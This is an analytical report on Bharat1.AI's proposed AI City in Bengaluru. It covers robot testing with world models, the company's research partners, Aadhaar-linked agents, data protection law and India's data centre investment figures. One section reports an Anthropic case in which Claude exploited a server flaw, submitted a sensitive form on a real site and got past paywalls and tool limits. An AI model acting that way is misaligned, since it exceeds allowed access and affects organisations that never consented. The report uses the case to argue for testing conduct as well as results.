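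The field is moving quickly. *RoboScape* (2025) still checked its world model on versions of one policy that lifted an object in a simulator. But all of these results come from robots handling objects, not from robots in traffic. Self-driving companies such as Waymo and Wayve also use world models to simulate roads, so a street-scale model is a reasonable idea, but Bharat1.AI would be competing with companies that already have large fleets and years of recordings.

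### A delivery robot at a crossing

Suppose a startup wants its delivery robot to cross a campus road without help. This example is hypothetical, since Bharat1.AI hasn't published a procedure.

1. **Recorded data.** Operators steer the robot through 5,000 crossings by remote control. They save the camera and lidar recordings, the wheel commands and the result of each crossing, including hesitations and near misses. They keep 500 crossings out of the training data, to check the world model's predictions.
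2. **Simulated variations.** The team starts from a real recording and changes one thing at a time. A scooter arrives faster, rain blurs the camera or a parked van hides the road. The robot's policy then has to cross in each simulated version.
3. **Pass criterion.** Before looking at any results, the team writes down what counts as a pass. The robot must touch nobody, must not force a vehicle to brake hard, and must finish 95% of crossings within a minute.
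4. **Trial on site.** The robot crosses the real road with an attendant holding a stop button. The team compares each crossing with the simulation, and if the two disagree, it corrects the world model and runs the variations again.

It is difficult to show that collisions are rare. If a robot makes *n* independent crossings without a collision, the team can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such crossings, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that crosses 20 times a day would hit something about every 50 days. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 crossings without a collision, which would take 50 robots 300 days at the same pace.

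Simulation could produce 300,000 crossings much faster, but today's world models aren't accurate enough to replace real crossings. The average error in *PrimeSim* was 2.8 percentage points, equivalent to 28 failures in every 1,000 attempts, which is far more than the collision rate the team wants to measure. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the policies in that work failed between 15% and 71% of the time, but the difference in scale is large. Engineers can already use a world model to choose the better of two mediocre policies and to find failures to fix, but not yet to certify that a good robot is safe.

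### From a campus to an Indian street

A robot that passes this test on campus could still fail on Sarjapur Road. In an office park, vehicles mostly move slowly, guards control the gates and many of the same people come every day. Outside, the robot would meet scooters riding against the traffic, stray dogs, vendors on the footpath, faded road markings and flooded gutters. This is a much bigger change than the moved basket in *WorldFailBench*. If no scooter rode the wrong way during the 300,000 campus crossings, those crossings provide no evidence of how the robot would respond to one that did.

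According to the release, tests will take place in "controlled, real-world conditions" at first and in "dynamic urban-scale environments" later. A controlled site makes tests safer and easier to repeat, but less representative of an ordinary street. Toyota's Woven City, which has separate streets for automated traffic, has the same limitation.

Bharat1.AI could reduce the problem by staging awkward events, with trained riders on scooters and dummies for pedestrians. It could then test on one public road at quiet hours and later at rush hour, with a new pass criterion at each stage. Recordings from Bengaluru should also be more useful for Indian streets than recordings from Arizona. This is probably the best argument for putting such a site in India, though it supports using a few ordinary streets more strongly than using 70 private acres.

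### What a credible test would need

An outsider could trust a pass from Bharat1.AI only if the company published its requirements before testing. Those requirements would have to state the conditions in which a result applies, such as dry weather and speeds below 20 kilometres an hour. The company would also have to publish failures and the number of attempts, since ten clean crossings mean little if it discarded the forty before them. It should keep some test scenarios secret, or developers will tune their robots to pass only the scenarios they know.

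The testers should be independent as well. Bharat1.AI needs its tenants to do well, because successful startups pay rent and attract others. An outside laboratory would need access to the robots' logs and the right to publish a bad result without the company's permission. Startups may reasonably object to exposing trade secrets, but a count of failures by type would reveal little about their code.

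The published accounts contain none of this. In the release, the company promised "measurable, verifiable intelligence systems" but named no measure. It is early to expect results, but the lack of requirements is harder to excuse, because a small team could draft a first version in a few weeks without a robot or a GPU.

### What happened when Claude used real websites

Software agents also need testing before release, but the tests themselves can cause trouble, as a recent case shows. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes actions that its model Claude should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to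 get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

These cases support Bharat1.AI's view that agents need testing for conduct as well as ability. A score based only on completed tasks could reward some of this behaviour, since an agent that gets past a paywall may finish sooner. The pass criterion therefore also has to cover how the agent reached its goal. The same applies to the delivery robot, which could cross quickly by making scooters brake.

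The cases also show the risk of testing on live systems, where an agent's mistakes can affect organisations that never agreed to take part. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Bharat1.AI could take the same precaution by testing software agents on copies of websites, with invented accounts and no real money.

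If the district is meant to test robots among 25,000 people, it would need low speeds, attendants, insurance and a simple way for anyone to report a problem. None of the published accounts describes these arrangements.

### Whether the research partners confirm a role

The company has named seven research partners whose work would suit the project, but there is little evidence of what they have agreed to do. The release listed six, and in April *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* added the Indian AI Research Organisation (IAIRO). IAIRO had formally launched only on 30 January, according to The Week's *India Signals Shift from AI Vision to Sovereign Execution* (2026).

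| Partner | What it is | Public confirmation of a role |
|---|---|---|
| Airawat Research Foundation | IIT Kanpur's non-profit for AI in cities | None apparent |
| SPARC | AI and security centre at the Indian Institute of Science | None apparent |
| BITS Pilani | Private technical university | None apparent |
| iSPIRT Foundation | Technology think tank | None apparent |
| IAIRO | New institute for foundational and applied AI | None apparent |
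| Wadhwani School | AI school at IIT Kanpur | Unknown |
| IIT Ropar | Public engineering institute in Punjab | Unknown |

SPARC is perhaps the best match, since its job advertisement describes research on how autonomous agents can coordinate safely, including ways to evaluate them and real-world pilots. The advertisement doesn't mention Bharat1.AI. It also calls the centre the Security, Privacy and AI Research Centre, while the press release has "Safety" instead of "Security", a small error that a closely involved partner would normally have caught.

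SPARC and iSPIRT may also represent one relationship rather than two separate endorsements. SPARC's founder, Kapil Vaswani, volunteers with iSPIRT and led its work on a framework for training AI on shared data, according to IIIT (2026).

The Airawat Research Foundation has seed money from India's education ministry to study how AI can improve city government. IIT Kanpur lists Airawat's agreements with Delhi's water board and the IT company TCS. It also lists IBM and Kanpur Smart City, but not Bharat1.AI. This is weak evidence that Bharat1.AI has no agreement with Airawat, because the list also seems to omit the state of Odisha, which signed a memorandum with Airawat on 11 February 2026, six days before Bharat1.AI's announcement (Careers360, *Odisha govt partners with IIT Kanpur to boost AI-driven urban governance*, 2026).

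The Odisha report gives a date, names both parties and describes the work. A prospective tenant or investor could ask Bharat1.AI for the same details about each partner, and for the name of the researcher in charge. Some of the seven partners may well have signed something, but a partner could also have agreed only to let the company use its name.

### An agent for each of 25,000 people

The company's most unusual experiment is Universal Basic Intelligence. According to *From Brain Drain To Base Camp*, each of the 25,000 people in the AI City would have "agentic digital twins" (software agents), alongside robots and self-driving vehicles. Soni told Deccan Herald that a journalist's agent could conduct preliminary interviews. In the keynote, he imagined agents that handle email and research and make their owners 1.5 to 2 times as effective.

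That last claim is easy to test. The company could give agents to a random half of the volunteers and compare the two groups' work after six months. The broader idea is harder to test because no published account defines "basic". It could mean a free chatbot or an agent that works all day, which would differ greatly in cost. At an assumed $20 a month, agents for 25,000 people would cost $6 million a year. For India's roughly 1.4 billion people, the same service would cost about $336 billion a year, so a universal version would have to be far cheaper.

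The participants are also a poor sample for studying universal access. AI researchers in Bengaluru can already use good agents and know how to correct them, so their success would be weak evidence that agents would work for a farmer with a basic phone or someone who can't read. If Bharat1.AI wants to study access for everyone, it should include such people from the start, which it could do without building a district.

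### What Aadhaar can prove about an agent

In the release, the company promised only to "strive to look at" anchoring agents to Aadhaar. In the keynote that Entrepreneur India reported, Soni said the purpose was to give people who deal with an agent a way to tell whether its owner is really behind it. Soni also suggested that a person's agent could take a job at a company and earn money for its owner. An employer or a bank would want to know who was responsible for such an agent.

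Aadhaar authentication checks a person's identity. The person gives an Aadhaar number, or a temporary substitute, together with a fingerprint, iris scan, face image or one-time password. An approved organisation sends these details in encrypted form to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs Aadhaar. UIDAI compares them with its records and answers yes or no. In a fuller version of the check, it also returns details such as name and address if the person consents.

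An agent has no fingerprint or Aadhaar number, so someone would have to build a way to link it to its owner. A service could authenticate the owner once and then issue the agent a digital key. The agent would sign its requests with that key, and a bank could check that the key belonged to an agent the owner had enrolled. CyStar's *Semantic Electronic Trust Utility* (2026) proposes a broader national system of reusable, privacy-preserving proofs that would work alongside Aadhaar and support AI agents. Such a system could, for example, let an agent prove that its owner is an adult without revealing the owner's Aadhaar number.

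Such a link would make it harder for one fraudster to run thousands of agents under invented names, and it would give the victim of a mistake someone to contact. But it wouldn't prove that the owner had approved a particular purchase, or that nobody had hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page. It also wouldn't prevent misconduct. If Claude had carried its user's verified identity, it could still have submitted the same sensitive form. The link might even lead people to blame the owner for a mistake that the model's developer caused.

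Agents could also weaken Aadhaar. An agent that reads its owner's text messages can read the one-time password too, so a successful check would no longer show that the owner was present. Designers would have to block agents from reading those messages, or require a fingerprint or face scan for anything important.

### The legal limits on using Aadhaar

A private company can't decide on its own to use Aadhaar. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act but struck down the provision that had let companies demand authentication under a contract. Parliament amended the Act in 2019 to allow voluntary use, mainly by banks and telecom companies. Since January 2025, the rules have also let a private organisation ask for permission if its service is in the public interest, for example by promoting innovation. It has to submit its proposal through a ministry or state department, and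 the central government decides.

Bharat1.AI might qualify under the innovation heading, but there is no published report that it has applied. Even with permission, it would have to tell people about other ways to identify themselves, and it couldn't refuse them a service for declining to use Aadhaar. It therefore couldn't require people to have an Aadhaar-linked agent in order to have a desk. It also couldn't keep people's fingerprints or iris scans for its own research.

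Offline verification is simpler. The person shows a code or file that UIDAI has digitally signed, and the company checks the signature without contacting UIDAI. The company is not allowed to collect or store the Aadhaar number. Offline verification would probably be enough to enrol an agent's owner. Some of the international researchers the company hopes to attract would need another form of identification, because foreigners generally have to live in India for 182 days within a year before they can enrol in Aadhaar.

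### Recording staff and visitors

A district that records faces, voices and movements would also come under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The government issued the rules under the Act in November 2025, but most duties don't apply until May 2027, 18 months later. Until then, rules from 2011 require written consent for sensitive data such as biometrics, but probably not for ordinary video. The first phase could therefore begin under fairly loose rules, while the AI City would have to meet the new ones.

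Under the Act, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a clear action. The company must first provide a plain-language notice that lists the data and the purpose and explains how to withdraw consent or complain. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and once someone withdraws, the company generally has to erase their data. For anyone under 18, the company needs a parent's verifiable consent, and the Act bars most tracking of children. The penalty for failing to protect personal data can reach Rs 250 crore ($26 million).

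These duties are manageable for researchers who join the project, who can read and sign a notice, but much harder to meet for other people on the site. An employer can process some data without consent for employment purposes, but training a world model for other companies hardly qualifies, and Bharat1.AI doesn't employ its tenants' staff. A sign at the gate would inform visitors, but it is doubtful that walking past it counts as the clear action consent requires. A cleaner or delivery rider who would lose a day's pay by staying out has little freedom to refuse.

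Withdrawal also creates a technical problem, because the company can delete a video of someone but can't easily remove its influence from a world model it has already trained. Under the Act, withdrawal doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful, and it is unclear whether the duty to erase would extend to the model. Blurring faces and number plates before storage would avoid much of the difficulty, but it would limit the research somewhat by hiding pedestrians' eyes, which a robot can often use to detect whether they have seen it. Developers could instead replace real faces with artificial ones that look in the same direction.

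The company's best legal argument is the Act's exemption for research, which applies if the organisation follows set standards and doesn't use the data to make decisions about particular people. A university studying how crowds move would have a good claim to the exemption, but a company that sells access to its recordings or builds products from them would have a weaker one. The exemption wouldn't cover a system that scored tenants' staff or decided whom to admit.

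iSPIRT has a method that could help. In iSPIRT's *Privacy in the Age of AI*, companies working on new drugs put encrypted patient data into a "Confidential Clean Room", which decrypts it only after checking that everyone has met the agreed conditions. Bharat1.AI could let startups train models on street recordings in the same way, without handing over the videos. This would limit leaks, but the company would still need a lawful reason to record people in the first place.

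There is a good case for recording willing adults on a private site, because robots will need experience of Indian conditions and the alternative may be to collect it on public roads, where nobody is notified. The case is much weaker for recording people who come to cook, clean or deliver. Bharat1.AI could meet most of this objection by recording only on marked streets at set hours and keeping an unrecorded route to every building. It would have to plan those routes before building the district.

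## How the plan compares with India's $200 billion data centre investment

Bharat1.AI's AI City would cost a reported $650 million, about 0.3% of the $200 billion that India hopes to attract, and no published account counts it in that total. If the company spent the full amount on data centres, it could build one medium-sized facility, not including the chips. Ministers have given very different time spans for the $200 billion, and most of that money is still only planned.

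### What the $200 billion covers

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, gave the $200 billion figure on 17 February 2026, but reports from that day differ on the period and on what the money covers. Roy reported as much as $200 billion for data centres "over the next few years". ThePrint's *‘India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres’* (2026) reported over $200 billion within two years. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026) also gives two years, but for investment across India's whole "AI ecosystem".

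In *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, Vaishnaw described an "investment opportunity" across five layers of AI: energy, infrastructure, chips, models and applications. This supports the broader reading of the $200 billion figure, under which a solar farm and a chatbot startup would both count. He was also describing an opportunity to invest, which is much weaker than a commitment.

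The Sunday Guardian's *Data Centres to be Major Pillar of India’s Growth Journey* (2026) reported that on 7 February, before the summit, Vaishnaw spoke of data centre investment reaching $200 billion. The figure therefore can't have come from the deals that companies announced at the summit, though those deals may have made it more believable.

| Date in 2026 | Minister | Amount | Period | Description |
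|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Vaishnaw | $200 billion | None reported | Expected total for data centres |
| 17 February | Vaishnaw | About $200 billion | Two years, or "the next few years" | Data centres, or all five layers |
| 20 February | Vaishnaw | Over $250 billion | None reported | Infrastructure commitments |
| 2 September | Goyal | Around $200 billion | None reported | Potential investment in data centres |
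| 26 October | Goyal | About $200 billion | Seven to eight years | Potential investment in data centres |

The $250 billion figure dates from the end of the summit and appears in Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026). It covers power systems and digital connectivity as well as data centres and computing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026). Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, later went back to the lower figure of $200 billion. In August, the headline of The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026) called it "investment commitments", but a week later Goyal's ministry described it as potential.

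The longer period matters more than the wording, because $200 billion is $100 billion a year over two years but $25 billion a year over eight. EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026) compares two reports of Goyal's October speech, one giving the period as seven to eight years and the other as eight.

### How much is real money

Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced about a third of the $200 billion before the summit began. Google planned to invest $15 billion, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, and Roy counted all three plans towards the total. Amazon's money is for expanding its Indian business generally, so some of it may have little to do with data centres. By June the brokerage ICICI Securities put the three companies' commitments at $80.5 billion, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026).

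Two Indian groups then pledged more than $200 billion between them. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spend at an even pace, they will invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years.

By autumn, announced investment had reached the target. Compute Forecast's *Data Centers Dominate India’s ₹19.14 Trillion Private Investment Pipeline* counts 116 private projects, worth about $202 billion in total, announced between April 2024 and September 2026. Much of this seems to be recent. The bank Nomura found that announced investment in India's IT services sector rose from 0.8% of GDP to 4.5% in a year, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges persist* (2026). Part of the rise came from developers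 raising the cost of projects they had already announced.

Spending is much lower than $200 billion. *Here's how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026) reports that the research firm Rubix put investment in Indian data centres at $13 billion to $15 billion for 2020 to 2024. Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for 2026.

On 1 February, the technology ministry put data centre investment at $70 billion under way and $90 billion announced. IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026) reports that an official factsheet repeated those figures in September. They are probably out of date, since they didn't change during seven months of new announcements. EconoTimes notes that the ministry didn't explain whether they are part of the $200 billion.

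The Sunday Guardian described the same $70 billion as "invested so far", but that is hard to believe, and "under way" is the safer reading. The factsheet put India's installed capacity at 1.57 gigawatts in August 2026. At the construction price that Adani gives for its new project, building that much capacity would cost about $12 billion. Servers would add a lot, possibly more than the buildings, but equipment and land would have to cost nearly five times as much as the buildings to bring the total to $70 billion.

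### The largest projects

Google's hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, is the furthest along of the gigawatt projects. Google is developing it on three campuses with Adani and Nxtra, the data centre arm of the telecom company Airtel. Construction began in April 2026, according to Outlook Business. A joint venture between Adani and the American company EdgeConneX is building the first 400 megawatts and expects to have them running within two and a half years. Full construction and installation of customers' equipment should take 40 to 48 months. That is longer than the 36 months in Bharat1.AI's announcement, even though the joint venture already has land and a contract with Google.

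OpenAI agreed in February to be the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The agreement starts at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. HyperVault's 1-gigawatt campus in Hyderabad would cost up to Rs 70,000 crore ($7.4 billion), including partners' money. The company has the land, but The News Minute reported that it would build in phases as it finds customers. Neither that report nor w.media's *HyperVault secures 264 acres for 1GW AI data center campus in Hyderabad* (2026) names OpenAI as a customer there. The OpenAI agreement and the Hyderabad campus may cover the same capacity, so adding their figures together could count it twice.

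Other plans also start with a small share of their announced capacity. *AI Impact Summit* (Kariappa, 2026) reported that Reliance intends to build several gigawatts and expected the first 120 megawatts in 2026. The engineering company Larsen & Toubro is building "gigawatt-scale" facilities for Nvidia's chips, beginning with 30 megawatts in Chennai and 40 in Mumbai, according to *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* (Puri). Building in stages is sensible, but the first stage can be much smaller than the announced size.

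In June, after the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced one of the largest plans, an investment of more than Rs 3 trillion ($32 billion) by the data centre company AirTrunk (The New Indian Express, *Hyperscale data centre specialist AirTrunk to invest Rs 3 lakh crore*, 2026).

| Investor | Announced sum | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | Pledge, with 120 megawatts due in 2026 |
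| Adani group | $100 billion by 2035 | Pledge, with work under way in Visakhapatnam |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030 | Commitment for its whole Indian business |
| AirTrunk | Over $32 billion | Plan announced in June |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years | Commitment |
| Google | $15 billion over five years | First 400 megawatts under construction |
| HyperVault and partners | Up to $7.4 billion | 264 acres secured |
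| Neysa | $1.2 billion | Half equity; the company was still seeking the debt in February |
| Bharat1.AI, AI City | $650 million | No site announced |

The sums above Bharat1.AI's add up to nearly $320 billion, but that total would be misleading. Adani is constructing buildings for Google, so both companies' figures may well include the same construction spending. The sums also cover periods ranging from four years to nearly ten.

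### What $650 million would buy

Adani's chief financial officer, Jugeshinder Singh, told investors in July that construction costs about Rs 70 crore to Rs 75 crore a megawatt, or $7.4 million to $7.9 million. At that price, the AI City's $650 million would pay for 82 to 88 megawatts. HyperVault's figures also work out at Rs 70 crore a megawatt, so the price seems to be typical for large Indian sites. At that rate, OpenAI's first 100 megawatts would cost about $740 million, more than the budget for the whole AI City.

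A facility of 82 to 88 megawatts would be fairly ordinary. *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (IANS, 2026) reports that the property consultancy Knight Frank counted 80 planned data centres in India's seven main markets. Of these, 17 are between 50 and 100 megawatts and 27 are larger.

Adani's price excludes the GPUs, which the customer will supply and which cost far more than the building. Neysa's $1.2 billion for more than 20,000 GPUs comes to just under $60,000 each, presumably including servers and networking. Bharat1.AI could buy about 11,000 at that price. Yotta's project, which uses newer chips, costs at least $96,000 per GPU, which would reduce the number to about 6,700.

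Neysa's cost per GPU could also change if the company borrows less or buys more GPUs than planned. Half of the $1.2 billion is debt, which it had not yet raised in February.

A working data centre needs chips as well as a building. At AM Group's ratio of about 500 chips per megawatt and Neysa's price per GPU, the chips would cost $30 million a megawatt, roughly four times as much as the construction. Bharat1.AI's full $650 million would pay for about 17 megawatts and 8,600 GPUs, leaving nothing for offices, laboratories or streets. BharatGen has secured more GPUs than that for its models.

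The cost of chips may also explain why two forecasts of India's data centre investment are less than a sixth of the $200 billion. The ratings agency Crisil expects India to reach 7.5 gigawatts by March 2030 with investment of just over Rs 3 trillion ($32 billion), according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). That is about Rs 50 crore for each new megawatt, below even Adani's price, so Crisil has almost certainly left out the chips. ThePrint cites a similar forecast by the consultancy KPMG, of over 8 gigawatts and $30 billion.

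If all 6 gigawatts of new capacity held GPUs at $30 million a megawatt, the chips would cost $180 billion and the total would be about $212 billion, so the ministers' figure and Crisil's could both be right. But India would need 3 million GPUs, 50 times the installed total of 60,000 reported in EnterpriseAM's *Blackstone backs India’s AI compute buildout with USD 1.2 bn Neysa investment*. Many of the new buildings will hold cheaper servers for ordinary cloud services, so the real total by 2030 is probably well below $200 billion.

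### Whether the AI City is in the total

Bharat1.AI's plan is probably not counted in the $200 billion. The government has published no itemised list, so nobody outside the government can be certain. Roy and Nolan together name about a dozen investors, and Bharat1.AI isn't among them. The company's press release of 17 February gave no cost for the plan, so officials had no sum to add unless the company had told the ministry privately.

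The broad definition could include the AI City, because a campus for AI startups fits into the applications layer, but the narrow definition covers only data centres and would exclude most of it. Either way, the AI City would be too small to change the total noticeably. Vaishnaw's total grew by $50 billion between 17 and 20 February, about 77 times the cost of the AI City.

Bharat1.AI can fairly describe its plan as part of the same wave of interest in AI. But the plan's appearance alongside the $200 billion in a news story doesn't mean the government has checked or is backing it.

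### Tax breaks and subsidised chips

The main national incentive is a tax holiday until 2047, which the government proposed in its budget of 1 February 2026. Without it, a foreign cloud company that serves customers worldwide from computers in India might face an Indian tax claim on part of its profits earned outside India. The holiday removes that risk for approved companies that use Indian data centres. They must serve customers in India through an Indian reseller, and the Press Information Bureau says those sales remain taxable as usual.

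A second measure covers a foreign company that uses a data centre owned by its Indian unit. The two could set an artificially low price between them to reduce the Indian tax bill. Under the new "safe harbour", the tax authorities accept a profit margin of 15% on the data centre's costs. A unit that spends Rs 100 crore would report Rs 15 crore of profit, pay tax on that and avoid a long dispute.

Indian companies asked whether the tax holiday for foreign firms put them at a disadvantage. Vaishnaw replied that domestic data centres would get the same benefits, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*. The article also cites an estimate that the package could attract up to $60 billion of foreign investment. Nomura partly credits the tax holiday for the record announcements.

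The tax holiday doesn't help the AI City much, because a company that rents offices and runs robot tests in Bengaluru has no foreign cloud revenue to exempt. The project might benefit indirectly if the holiday leads to more computing capacity and lower prices for renting it, though foreign customers may take most of that capacity.

The IndiaAI Mission matters more to the Superpark's tenants. Its budget of Rs 10,300 crore ($1.1 billion) is less than 1% of the $200 billion and less than twice the AI City's reported cost. In February the Mission offered 38,000 GPUs at Rs 65 ($0.69) an hour, and the government promised to add 20,000 more within weeks. Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers* describes a planned second phase with more research and shared computing.

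To get these GPUs, users register on a government portal, prove who they are and submit a short proposal listing what they need, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science, in work supported by Amazon's cloud business. Established researchers' requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs are approved automatically if they don't ask for a subsidy and capacity is free. A committee reviews larger requests and any that need a subsidy, which can cover up to 40% of the cost. The full subsidy lowers the price of a lower-tier GPU from about Rs 116 an hour to about Rs 70. Foreign cloud companies charged roughly Rs 325 to Rs 363 an hour for an older Nvidia chip, the A100.

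### What a research campus could add

Data centres by themselves do little for Indian startups. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, took more than 80% of the new data centre space occupied in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India’s data centre industry* (2026). They may use it to serve customers anywhere in the world. A gigawatt of data centre capacity in Visakhapatnam could therefore make India a large exporter of computing without producing many Indian AI companies.

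A campus could supply some of what is missing. Founders can meet partners and early customers there, as Nuspark's founders did. Robot developers could collect recordings of Indian streets and stage tests that no data centre can host. These things cost little compared with chips. Even the full $650 million is about what investors put into one cloud company, Neysa, as equity.

The campus would depend on computing built by others, much as an office depends on a power station it doesn't own. A startup can rent GPUs without joining a campus, but a campus of AI startups is of little use if they can't get GPUs. The disagreement is over which shortage is holding India back. Forrester thinks it is reliable computing, which favours the data centres, while NeuroDX complains that few Indians work on foundational AI, which favours the campus.

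There is a little evidence that chips weren't the only shortage. The Centre for Society and Policy found that the IndiaAI Mission had arranged more than 34,000 GPUs by May 2025, but by November had allocated only 22,754, to 194 people and organisations, including 33 startups and small businesses. Slow paperwork or late installation could explain the gap. The finding is a year old, and by September 2026 there were almost no spare GPUs on the world market.

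On balance, a good campus would usefully complement the data centres and be cheap to try. But that argument applies equally to the existing Superpark, a larger ARTPARK or a new 70-acre district. To make a strong case for the district, Bharat1.AI would have to show that tenants had outgrown a building.

### Karnataka's share

Most of the new computing capacity will be far from Bengaluru. Crisil expects Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad to get about three-quarters of the 6 gigawatts, which leaves roughly 1.5 gigawatts for the rest of India. Knight Frank counts 80 planned facilities, including 34 in Mumbai and 15 in Hyderabad. Telangana officials say HyperVault chose Hyderabad after a competition between six states.

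Geography is part of the reason. Mumbai and Chennai are landing points for undersea cables, and Visakhapatnam is also on the coast. Bengaluru is inland and about 900 metres above sea level. Its mild climate makes cooling easier, but the city pumps much of its drinking water uphill from the Cauvery river, around 100 kilometres away. In early 2024 many of its wells ran dry and residents queued for water from tankers.

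Karnataka has offered incentives for data centres since 2022 and plans a 500-megawatt park near Hoskote, which would equal almost a third of India's present capacity. The state intends to supply the park with treated wastewater, which is a good answer to the objection that data centres take drinking water. But Karnataka already sends treated water from Bengaluru to fill village lakes in the dry district of Kolar, so it would have to show that supplying the park wouldn't reduce the amount Kolar receives.

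Power is harder to judge from outside. A developer needs a substation and transmission lines near the site, as well as enough generation in Karnataka. If the Hoskote project gets them, it could be the most useful public project for the AI City because it would put large-scale computing nearby, though most tenants could operate without it.

### Objections to the national programme

The most serious objection is that the grid may not be able to meet demand. Crisil expects that by March 2030, data centre capacity will equal about 80% of current peak power demand in Visakhapatnam, 60% in Mumbai and 20% in Hyderabad. The government's Central Electricity Authority thinks data centres across India could need 17 gigawatts by 2031–32. ICICI Securities warned of late power connections, and Nomura named power and water as the main constraints.

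Ministers accept there is a problem. At a meeting with Goyal in September, officials and companies discussed planning substations for groups of data centres, giving each site two power lines and approving its full load from the first day. They also discussed setting aside land that already has power and making it easier to buy renewable energy from other states. Vaishnaw points to India's rebuilt grid and its nuclear power reforms. The grid measures could help within a few years, but new reactors will come too late for most of the projects above.

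The economist Shruti Rajagopalan (2026), in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, calls energy "a real political economy bottleneck" and says tax uncertainty burdens venture funding. She also observes that the technology ministry promotes investment more than it regulates. This is a good reason for caution about the totals, because the ministry that adds up the pledges is also responsible for attracting them.

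ICICI Securities projects that data centres' water use will more than double by 2030. HyperVault has promised a "water-neutral" design in Hyderabad, which usually means returning or saving as much water as a site uses. The promise is hard to check because the reports on the project give no volume or method.

Data centres also create few jobs for their cost. HyperVault's campus would take about $1.1 million of investment for each of its 7,000 expected jobs, and that count includes temporary construction jobs. The AI City would cost $26,000 for each of its 25,000 people, but most of them would bring existing jobs with them, so the comparison overstates its advantage. HyperVault says its campus will also support suppliers of power, cooling and networks. Any larger benefit would come from Indian companies that use the computing, and nobody seems to have measured it.

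Crisil is more optimistic about the business risk. Customers have signed long-term contracts for nearly half of the upcoming capacity, and new contracts run for 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12. Building costs are about a fifth lower than in several competing Asian markets. The rest of the upcoming capacity still needs customers, and ICICI Securities counts a further 10.5 gigawatts for which developers have only acquired land.

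The last concern is foreign ownership. American companies will control much of India's new capacity, although Reliance and Adani have pledged more than the three American cloud companies combined. The American investment firm Blackstone also backs both AirTrunk and Neysa. Nolan reported that Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral argued at the summit that every organisation needs to control the "turn-on and turn-off button" for its AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, replied that no country can realistically build everything itself. Vaishnaw has described India's approach as "self-reliant yet globally integrated".

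Bharat1.AI wouldn't change this balance. It is an Indian company with Indian founders, but its tenants would rely on Nvidia's chips and software, and probably on Neysa or an American cloud. They would own the models and data they produced. That ownership would be valuable as long as they could move their work to another supplier when prices rose or access stopped.
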